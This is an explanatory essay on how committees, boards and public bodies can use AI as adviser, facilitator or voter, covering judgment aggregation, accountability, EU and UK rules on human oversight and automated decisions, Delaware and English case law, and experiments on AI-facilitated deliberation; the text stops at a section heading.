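# Using AI in group decisions: how committees, companies and public bodies should do it, and where the limits lie

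## How groups reach judgments and where AI can enter

In group decision-making, several people acting as a committee, court, board, agency or company reach one judgment or course of action. Some groups vote, some talk until nobody objects, and many do both under rules set by statute or charter. Artificial intelligence (AI) here means software that can summarise documents, score cases, draft text or recommend a verdict. Groups can use it in several ways, from one member consulting a chatbot in private to the whole group giving a system a vote.

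Disagreements about how groups should use AI tend to concern four questions: whether a group can check the advice it gets, what happens to its judgment when several members rely on one system, when a conclusion still counts as the group's own, and who answers for it if it is wrong. Answering any of them requires some account of what a group's judgment is. Readers understand a news report that a court found a contract void or that a regulator thinks a bridge is unsafe, but it is harder to say who or what holds the belief in such a case.

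### What makes a group an agent

Philosophers call a group that holds beliefs and goals of its own, and acts on them, a group agent. The philosopher Christian List, who developed much of the theory with Philip Pettit, does not define the term by describing some special way of acting together. Instead List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, starts from a general definition of an agent, one that can fit people, animals and machines, and then checks whether a group can meet it. The definition has three conditions:

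- Representation: the entity has states that encode how things are. These serve as its beliefs.
- Motivation: the entity has states that encode how it would like things to be. These serve as its goals.
- Action: the entity can respond to its surroundings and act on them, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

Even a thermostat loosely meets these conditions, since it registers the actual temperature, holds a target temperature and switches the heating on or off to close the difference. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) adds that there is little to gain from viewing a thermostat this way, because a mechanical explanation is simpler. The conditions don't include consciousness, and List tentatively argues in the same paper that group agents have no conscious experience.

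A company can also meet the conditions. Its accounts and forecasts represent the state of its business, its board sets targets, and its staff sign contracts and close factories accordingly. List imagines pedestrians converging unforeseeably in a town centre and setting off a stampede in which people get hurt. Each pedestrian has beliefs and goals, but the crowd cannot meet the conditions because it has no store of information that guides it as a whole, no aim, and no way to turn an aim into collective action. Shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at the same time don't meet the conditions either, because they lack the same organisation.

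Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent either. When two people carry a piano downstairs, they share an intention, and their intentions explain everything they do. List calls this joint action and sees no need to add a third agent. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes what a group needs beyond joint action: it must act flexibly as its goals require, its members must go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice they construct, and the group must in this way become able to make and honour commitments. A voting rule is one way to construct such a voice.

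Talk of what a company believes may still seem only a figure of speech. Anthony Quinton, another philosopher, held that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. List allows that Quinton may be right about the working class, which has as little structure as the pedestrians, but argues from two premises that the view fails for firms, courts and states.

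List's first premise is that social scientists cannot explain how certain groups behave without ascribing agency to them. Economists model a firm as an agent that maximises expected profit given its beliefs about the market, and game theorists treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the Cold War. His second premise, from the philosophy of science, is that if scientists cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, they have reason to believe it really has that property, much as the role of a force in physical explanations is a reason to believe in the force. It follows that such groups really are agents, though List claims this only "prima facie", because some further consideration could defeat it.

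The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise, and the claim about the social sciences is the easier one to challenge. An economist might find it convenient to model a firm as an agent but still be able, with more work, to explain the same behaviour through managers and shareholders. In his chapter, List assumes that a case can be made for both premises but does not set it out in full. Moen, of the Australian National University, argues that a group can come to form false beliefs, and that treating groups as agents will then not help explain or predict what they do. He does not deny that it may be right to hold some groups responsible.

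In List's realism, a group still depends on its members. *Group agency and social ontology* summarizes his work with Pettit and describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations. A committee's beliefs come largely from its members' judgments, which some rule has to combine.

### The licensing panel and the discursive dilemma

An aggregation procedure is a rule that turns members' individual judgments into one group judgment. Majority vote is the most familiar, and a small example shows where it fails. Suppose a panel of five members, A to E, decides clinic licences for a public body. The law requires them to license a clinic if the building is safe and the staff are competent, and to refuse otherwise. They judge one application as follows.

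| Member | Is the building safe? | Are the staff competent? | Should the clinic get a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 |

Each member's answer in the last column follows from their other two answers, but the majority judgments are inconsistent. A majority holds that the building is safe, and a majority holds that the staff are competent. Yet a majority also holds that the clinic should not have a licence, even though the law gives one to any clinic that meets both conditions.

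Legal scholars were the first to identify the problem. According to List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, Kornhauser and Sager described it in 1986 for a court of three judges who must rule on a breach of contract, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Pettit then restated it for any group and any subject matter, according to Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, so it applies equally to political assemblies and expert committees. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

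It arises because the questions bear on one another. If the panel only had to say whether the building is safe, or to answer several unrelated questions, its majority judgments could never contradict one another. According to List, inconsistent majorities are possible exactly when the matters for decision include three or more statements that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from them can. For the panel these are "the building is safe", "the staff are competent" and "the clinic should not get a licence", since any two of them are compatible but all three are not.

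### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes on whether the building is safe and whether the staff are competent, then derives the licence decision from the results. Both votes pass, so the clinic opens, although three of the five members would keep it shut. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on the licence, and the clinic stays shut. The panel then has no grounds for refusal that a majority shares. Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma*, describes two options. The panel can take no position on the premises, or it can adopt one that is consistent with the refusal. Here any consistent position overrules a majority, because the panel would have to record that the building is unsafe or that the staff are incompetent, and in each case three members think otherwise.

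Voting on premises can overrule even a unanimous group. List's chapter on responsibility gives a variant of the contract case in which a defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three would clear him. But each premise passes 2 to 1, so a court that votes on the premises finds him liable.

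The duty to give reasons is an argument for voting on the premises. Republican theorists of democracy, who understand freedom as protection from arbitrary interference, want the state to act on public reasons so that citizens can contest what it does. Dietrich reports that people often take this to favour premise-based voting. If the panel votes only on the licence, the owner of a rejected clinic learns that she has lost, but not whether to repair the roof or replace the head nurse. The argument against premise-based voting is that most of the panel, having looked at the whole file, think the clinic should not open.

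A cleverer rule might seem to be the answer, but in 2002 List and Pettit proved that the room for one is small. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two separate statements and their conjunction. The panel's set does, if one reads "the clinic should get a licence" as short for "the building is safe and the staff are competent". The theorem concerns four requirements:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual judgments, provided that each member is consistent and answers every question.
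- The rule always delivers a group judgment that is consistent and answers every question.
- The rule settles each question by the members' answers to that question alone, and in the same way for every question.
- The rule gives all members equal weight.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on every question does not guarantee consistent answers. The premise-based procedure decides the licence from the members' answers to other questions. A panel that votes only on the licence leaves the questions about the building and the staff unanswered, and one that lets A decide everything does not give its members equal weight.

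Some procedures make this trade-off differently, and the panel's decision can depend on their details. One that Dietrich lists is the sequential rule, under which a group takes questions in a fixed order and skips any whose answer already follows from earlier results. If the panel votes on the building and the staff first, the clinic gets its licence. If it votes on the licence first and the building second, it refuses the licence and finds the building safe, which implies, without a vote, that the staff are incompetent. Another is the distance-based rule, which picks the consistent position that departs least from the members' views. If each disagreement between the group and a member counts as one, three of the panel's four consistent positions tie at seven. One of the three grants the licence and two refuse it, so the rule doesn't decide whether the clinic gets its licence.

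Much of this research aims to find procedures that are fair to members. Dietrich contrasts this with an epistemic approach, where the goal is to find procedures that tend to give correct answers by some independent standard. A group that takes the epistemic approach may give more weight to members who are better informed or more competent.

### Five places where AI can enter

Before a panel votes, its members read the file, discuss it and make up their minds. An AI system can be used at any of these stages, in the vote itself, or in place of the vote.

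AI can be one member's private adviser. Suppose C, who doubts that the staff are competent, runs their records through an AI system at home and is persuaded that they are. The vote is now 4 to 1 that the staff are competent and 3 to 2 in favour of the licence. If the panel votes on the conclusion, C's change of mind opens the clinic, and the other four may never learn what prompted it. The clinic would have opened even without that change if the panel voted on the premises.

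A shared briefing goes to every member at once. The panel's secretary might have an AI system condense the application into three pages for all five members. If those pages leave out a fire inspector's complaint and nobody opens the full file, all five judge the building without knowing about the complaint. In both arrangements the system is an AI adviser, meaning that it gives members information or a recommendation before they decide.

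An AI facilitator helps run the discussion. It may summarise what members have said, draft a statement for them to amend, or prompt a member who has kept silent. It can affect the result without offering any view of the clinic. Under the sequential rule, for example, a facilitator that proposes the panel's order of business is in effect proposing whether the clinic opens.

With a counted AI judgment, the system judges the file separately from the members, and its verdict enters the aggregation procedure as a vote or a weight. The panel must then decide which questions the system votes on and how much its vote counts. If the system has one vote and votes yes on everything, the building and the staff pass 4 to 2 and the licence ties at 3 to 3, so the panel needs a rule for ties. If its vote counts double, the licence passes 4 to 3. The panel can also let the system vote only on the building,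 if that is where its record is good, and leave the other questions to people.

Finally, the panel can give an AI system a seat or delegate power to it. A seat would make the system a member, with rights to speak, propose and vote like those of A to E. The panel would then be a mixed group, one whose members include both people and AI systems. The panel could also delegate power to a system that has no seat, for example by letting it grant or refuse all routine renewals without a vote.

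In practice, an AI system can occupy more than one of these places at once. If the panel's rules require members to give written reasons for departing from the system's recommendation but not for following it, the recommendation is formally advice, yet it has some of the force of a vote.

### Dependence, accountability, liability and culpability

When C accepts the system's output about the staff, she may have no grounds of her own for the belief. Epistemic dependence is holding a belief on the strength of a source whose grounds one does not have or cannot assess. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described a layperson B who has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe something. B may not have made the inquiry, may lack the training to make it, and may be unable to assess or even understand A's evidence, but B has reasons to think that A made the inquiry.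 Hardwig, writing about human experts, argued that B's belief can still be rational, because in a complex culture nobody could check more than a fraction of what bears on their beliefs.

Members of a group can depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. In his view, either a person can know something without possessing the evidence, or the team is the knower, and its members may say "we know" even though none of them may say "I know".

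*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement but usually has to leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Publishing a panel's minutes would make the panel transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as a help to accountability rather than a form of it, because nobody in particular has to read the minutes or ask about them.

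A person or organisation is liable when the law can make them pay compensation or bear a penalty. When Bovens wrote, most Western countries accepted that organisations could be liable under civil, administrative and even criminal law, though they usually exempted public bodies from criminal liability.

An agent is culpable for an act if it deserves moral blame for it. According to List, an agent is fit to bear responsibility only if it can make moral judgments and be guided by them, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and controls its choice. When blame seems due but no one meets such conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

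Accountability, legal liability and blame do not always go together. Suppose the panel licenses the clinic because of a forged safety certificate that no reasonable check would have exposed, and a ceiling falls on a patient. The health ministry can still require the panel to explain what it relied on. Whether the licensing body owes the patient money depends on the country's law. The five members may deserve no blame, though the forger deserves a good deal.

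## The case for AI that advises while people decide

One view is that AI may inform a group's decision, but identifiable people must make it. The licensing panel could have an AI adviser summarise each application, compare staff records with the professional register and recommend a verdict. The five members would still vote, the recommendation would not count as a vote, and an outsider could find out how each member voted.

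A supporter of this view may accept that the system predicts building failures better than any of the five members and still want the members to decide, because a public body or company owes the people it affects more than accuracy.

### Reasons for leaving the decision to people

A panel member is accountable in Bovens's sense because a court or a parliamentary committee can question her about her vote, the ministry can refuse to reappoint her, and a prosecutor can charge her if she took a bribe. An AI system can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe how the system reached its recommendation. The system also has no salary, post or reputation to lose, and switching it off is a loss to the people who use it.

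People can answer for a system's general performance without deciding each case. The ministry could hold the panel's chief executive to account for buying a bad system, and the chief executive could explain why the panel chose it and how often it errs. But the owner of a rejected clinic wants to know what was wrong with her clinic, and a manager who never opened the file can only repeat what the system produced. The argument from accountability is therefore strongest where a body owes people an answer about their own cases, and weaker for routine renewals that nobody disputes.

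Members can also notice things the system was not designed to assess. Suppose the AI scores buildings from inspection reports, which don't cover roads. D, a member who lives nearby, knows that the only road to the clinic floods every winter. Because she has a vote, she can raise the flooding, ask for an adjournment and refuse to support the licence until someone has looked into it.

This argument was easier to make about older scoring tools with fixed inputs. A general-purpose language model can read the whole file, including a neighbour's letter about the road, and may spot a problem that five busy people miss. It still can't use facts that nobody has written down or told it, and members often know such facts. But members also have prejudices, and one who overrides the system because of a flooded road may later override it because of an applicant's accent. How much a group gains from human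 deciders depends on what relevant facts they know that the system doesn't, which may be very little if all five have read only the same file.

Changing institutions is also disruptive. Statutes give powers to panels, boards and ministers, and the rules on quorum, conflicts of interest, dismissal and appeal are written for human decision-makers. An AI adviser can replace a civil servant's briefing within this arrangement. A panel can try one for six months and then drop it without amending a statute or unseating anyone, and its procedure for combining members' views stays the same. This is a reason for caution more than a principle, and it has less force where the existing procedure is slow or biased, because keeping the procedure also keeps those faults.

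### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns part of this view into legal duties for providers and deployers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers use them. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the fields where high-risk systems are found.

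Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
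- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Overseers must have these powers, but the list does not require a person to take each decision. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A system that acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it might satisfy the article. The Act requires less in this respect than the adviser view.

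The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It says the two people may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the system's operator. Two officers who talk until they agree have arguably not verified anything separately, so the rule requires something that an ordinary committee discussion does not provide. However, the two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.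 This exception is wide, because police and border forces are obvious users of such systems.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out deployers' duties. A deployer must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and must give them the support they need. A company can't meet this duty just by making a department responsible. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must tell people when a system in one of the fields the Act lists makes or assists decisions about them. The police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people in recorded footage.

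None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of either article. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

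Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to the licensing panel at all. The preamble to the 2026 regulation cites tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example of where bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk. If the panel's adviser is such a tool, the two articles would not be legally binding, but they would still be a useful model for the panel's rules of procedure.

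### Automated decisions about individuals

An older rule covers decisions about people, whatever the system's risk class. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

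The article protects individuals, so it could cover a doctor who applies for a licence in her own name but not a company that runs a chain of clinics. It applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which on a literal reading excludes a panel that votes after reading an AI recommendation. But in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

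The wording of Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider simplification of digital law. An early compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the whole package. Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article remains in force until the two sides adopt a new text.

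The United Kingdom kept a very similar rule after leaving the EU and has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The new regime came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The official text of the parallel police rules, *Automated individual decisionmaking* (2018), records the same date for any of those rules not already in force.

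The 2025 test spells out what "solely" means, but the reform also relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes the old article as largely prohibiting such decisions when they had significant effects. Organisations may now generally make them if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. For other data, UK law now often allows a person to step in only after a complaint, whereas on the adviser view a person should make the decision in the first place.

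Parliament did not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations that declare human involvement meaningful or not in particular kinds of case. For the intelligence services, the same Act sets a much weaker test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Decisions by an official who approves every recommendation unread would therefore not count as entirely automated, even though it is hard to call that involvement meaningful.

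The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What is ADM* (2026) tells organisations to consider together whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. They need to identify the decision correctly, or they may look for human involvement at the wrong point. If an AI system screens out half the panel's applicants before the meeting, the decision about those applicants was made during the screening, even if the members discuss the rest carefully. The guidance leaves room for ordinary assistance, since a generative AI tool that summarises a meeting will seldom have legal or similar effects. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* summarises the draft as requiring human involvement to be active and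 not tokenistic.

### Company directors and their advisers

Company law separated advice from decision in a similar way long before AI. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law places a company's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Under section 141(e), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on advice from anyone else, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's "professional or expert competence" and the person was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

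Directors need this protection because, like Hardwig's layperson, they have to rely on experts. No board can recalculate every valuation or repeat every engineering survey. But shareholders elect directors for their judgment, and can sue or replace them if it is poor. If a board promised in advance to do whatever a consultant recommended, the people the shareholders elected would no longer be making the decisions. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), a Delaware court refused to uphold a shareholder agreement requiring directors to follow the majority of a group of agents or, failing that, an arbitrator. The court held that directors had to remain free to use their own best judgment. Delaware has since relaxed this principle in places, and a 2024 amendment lets companies make some contracts with their shareholders that restrict what the board may do.

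Reliance also has to be more than a formality. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, who had not properly informed himself about the company's value. When the directors invoked section 141(e), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance" and that the presentation did not qualify as a report.

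Directors who relied on an AI system might struggle to invoke the same section. An AI system is not an officer or an employee, and calling it "any other person" stretches the phrase. Delaware's general definition of a person includes companies and other associations as well as individuals, but it does not mention software. The vendor does count as a person, but selling a general-purpose model doesn't give it expert competence in valuing hospitals, and its terms of service may disclaim any. Directors might argue instead that the output became a company record once somebody filed it, but that reading would protect reliance on almost anything stored on a company's computers.

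The section's purpose partly supports the opposite reading. It protects boards that choose competent sources carefully, and a board may be able to test an AI system on a thousand past cases, which it could hardly do with a consultant. It is uncertain how a Delaware court would weigh this against the wording. It is safer for a finance director or outside expert to examine the AI's output and present their own report, on which the board can rely in the ordinary way. *Van Gorkom* suggests that this person must understand the figures they pass on.

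### Delegation and fixed policies in public bodies

Public bodies face tighter limits, because a legislature chose who should hold their powers. In English law, a body with a statutory power must normally exercise it itself unless the statute allows delegation, and other common-law countries have similar rules. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the Court of Appeal held that the suspension of several dockers was invalid because the board responsible for discipline had left the decision to its port manager.

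*Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) allows civil servants to decide in a minister's name, partly because ministers could not take every decision themselves and partly because they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. An AI system probably could not count as such an official, and the licensing panel isn't a government department. Parliament can expressly authorise automation, as it did in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Without such a provision, a panel that let a system refuse licences would risk having a court set the refusals aside. The panel avoids that risk if it reads the system's advice but really makes the decision itself.

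In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the court quashed the housing minister's decision because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. A company wanted to dig for sand and gravel on farmland. The housing minister signed the refusal himself, but his policy was to refuse permission in such cases whenever the agriculture minister objected. A panel whose settled practice is to refuse every clinic that its AI adviser advises against would be open to the same complaint.

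The law also forbids an authority to apply a policy without considering the individual case, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the government had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25 each, and a company had spent millions on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid explained that an authority may have a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". On this basis, the panel could treat an adviser's score below 60 as a reason to refuse, but it could not lawfully turn away an owner who wanted to show that the score was based on the previous building's plans.

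### What the view asks of a committee

A committee that wants to follow the adviser view has to settle who decides and write it down. For the panel, that means minutes that record each member's vote and name the person who monitors the system and reports its errors. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart of job titles doesn't record whether anyone with the right training looked at a particular application.

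Members also need to see the grounds for the recommendation. If they see only a score of 55, they can do little but accept or ignore it. If they also have the fire inspector's report, the passages the summary draws on and a record of the kinds of building the system tends to misjudge, they can find specific points to dispute. They don't have to recheck every figure, but they at least need good reasons to trust the parts they leave unchecked.

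Members also need time to check the AI's advice. If a panel considers 60 applications in a three-hour meeting, each gets three minutes, and a rule that members must consider every case on its merits will not change that. Some of the hours an AI adviser saves have to go into checking its work. A body that brings in a system to eliminate all the reading time leaves its members no time to check.

Members must also be free to reject a recommendation, adjourn for more evidence or stop using the system without damaging their careers. If they have to give written reasons for rejecting the system's advice, they should also have to give them for following it, so that agreeing does not take less paperwork.

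One objection is that even then, the members' final decision may be a formality. If they nearly always accept the recommendation, the system in effect decides the cases while they take the blame, and their vote makes people seem more involved than they are. Recruitment provides some evidence of this. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice.

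Supporters can answer that employers who behave this way are failing to follow the view, and that tests such as the UK's exist to catch them. For that answer to hold, there must be a way to distinguish real involvement from nominal involvement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. Counting how often the panel agrees with its adviser is easy but gives an auditor little information. If the panel follows the advice in 98 cases out of 100, the members may be approving everything unread, or the adviser may have been right 98 times. To find out which, someone has to check whether the members noticed when the advice was wrong, planting a few errors if necessary.

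## The case for AI that organises the discussion

Supporters of AI facilitation think groups lose a great deal because members don't share all their facts and doubts. If D never mentions what she knows about the flooded road, an AI adviser cannot pass it on. Supporters want the system to help members exchange reasons, for instance by asking D what she knows about the site, and to leave the decision to the members.

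A skilled human facilitator can do this too, but few committees can afford one for a routine meeting. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, looked up 316 American facilitators in an online directory and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

The same researchers distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time or prompting quiet members, from content interventions, such as recommending an option. A strict version of the view allows only process interventions. A looser version also lets the system draft statements and raise counterarguments, so it chooses words and reasons even though it takes no part in the decision.

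### Drafting statements that members rank and criticise

The early model for AI drafting is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who put reasoned public discussion at the centre of his theory of democracy. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay by the system's developers, describes the procedure:

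1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings like ballots in an election and shows the members the winner or the top few.
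5. The members rank the statements they see and write criticisms of the one that comes first.
6. The system drafts revised statements in response. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

One question took about 15 minutes. Steps 3 and 4 simulate an election by aggregating predicted votes. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects, this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

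Tessler's team found that participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The system produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions. The team replicated these findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

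These results all concern approval and agreement. The voting age has no correct answer to check against, so the experiments can't show whether groups that converged also came closer to the truth. The method would suit the licensing panel when it sets policy, for example on how much fire risk to accept in clinics in converted houses. On a factual question, such as whether a particular roof will hold, all five members may endorse a false statement.

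### Drawing out what only one member knows

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups fail to share facts. The experimenter gives each member facts that favour a mediocre option, although all the facts together favour a better one. Groups are bad at pooling their facts to find the better option, because people tend to repeat facts that others already have and to mention facts that support their own first choice.

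Alsobay and colleagues gave such a task to 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes of online chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sports event. If a favourable fact counts as plus one and an unfavourable fact as minus one, the ten facts about each city gave Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member had only some of the facts, and these put Myloria first.

Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start urging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a person recruited online like the participants or the language model GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities.

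Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts on average than groups without help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They did so without sending more messages. One likely reason is that the AI called on people by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

| Share of groups in which... | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
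|---|---|---|---|---|
| every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| the facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| the group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Participation improved, but accuracy did not. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, and with about 70 groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

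The table also suggests where the groups went wrong. In 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator, members mentioned enough facts for a simple count of good and bad points to favour Eldoron, yet only 23% chose it. Groups need not give every fact equal weight, but the gap is large. Facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the other cities. Members seem to have heard the new information but kept judging by their first impressions.

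Earlier hidden-profile research supports this. According to a review of 24 studies cited by Alsobay and colleagues, groups choose correctly far more often when every member has all the facts from the start. If four members of the panel have already settled on granting the licence, D's report of the flooding may change little, however well the system draws it out. It might work better to have each member write down what they know and to circulate these notes before anyone states a preference, but the experiment did not test this.

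Participants thought the AI was better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, against 9 for the humans, and one participant complained of being singled out. The human facilitators were not professionals, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the AI would do against a trained facilitator.

### Arguing for the minority

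Members may also keep quiet because disagreeing is risky. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, created this situation in 12 four-person groups in Korea. Three members of each group were "seniors", and the fourth was a "junior" whose bonus the seniors would decide. Each group had to choose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire, with instructions that steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards an ambitious one.

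Each group did one task unaided and the other with an AI devil's advocate, which posted a polite counterargument after about every eight messages. With the AI, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished, did not change significantly.

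*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, of 24 groups, that added a second design. In this design, the junior could send the system a private message, which the system reworded and posted as its own. The system also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that the seniors couldn't tell which points came from the junior. The researchers did not tell the seniors about the private channel.

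The researchers expected this relay to protect juniors, but it left them worse off. Juniors rated their psychological safety at 4.25 on average without AI, 4.08 with the plain devil's advocate and 3.17 with the relay. Their average ratings of the overall experience, in the same order, were 3.79, 4.92 and 2.92. The study describes participation as higher with the relay, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed more characters but sent no more messages than before, and the difference in typing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

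Interviews suggest an explanation. One senior said of the system, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." If the group dismissed a junior's point for this reason, she could not defend it without revealing that it was hers. The system could also take up to eight messages to post her point, by which time the conversation might have moved on.

Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so neither study can show whether dissent made decisions more accurate. Juniors who had the plain devil's advocate have the same average safety score (4.08) and standard deviation in both studies, so the 2026 study probably includes the 2025 groups and adds less evidence than a separate study would. The relay result comes from only 12 juniors. Both studies, like the Microsoft experiment, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might argue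 better, but people could still ignore it because it is a machine.

Suppose E is the panel's newest member and her reappointment depends on the chair. If a system posts her doubts about the staff as its own and the others ignore them, she may decide there is no point in raising them herself. It looks safer for the system to argue routinely against whatever most members favour, since this makes disagreement normal without using her words. But the system is then doing more than managing the process, and if its arguments are persuasive, it can change members' minds even though it has no vote.

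### Helping the losing side accept the result

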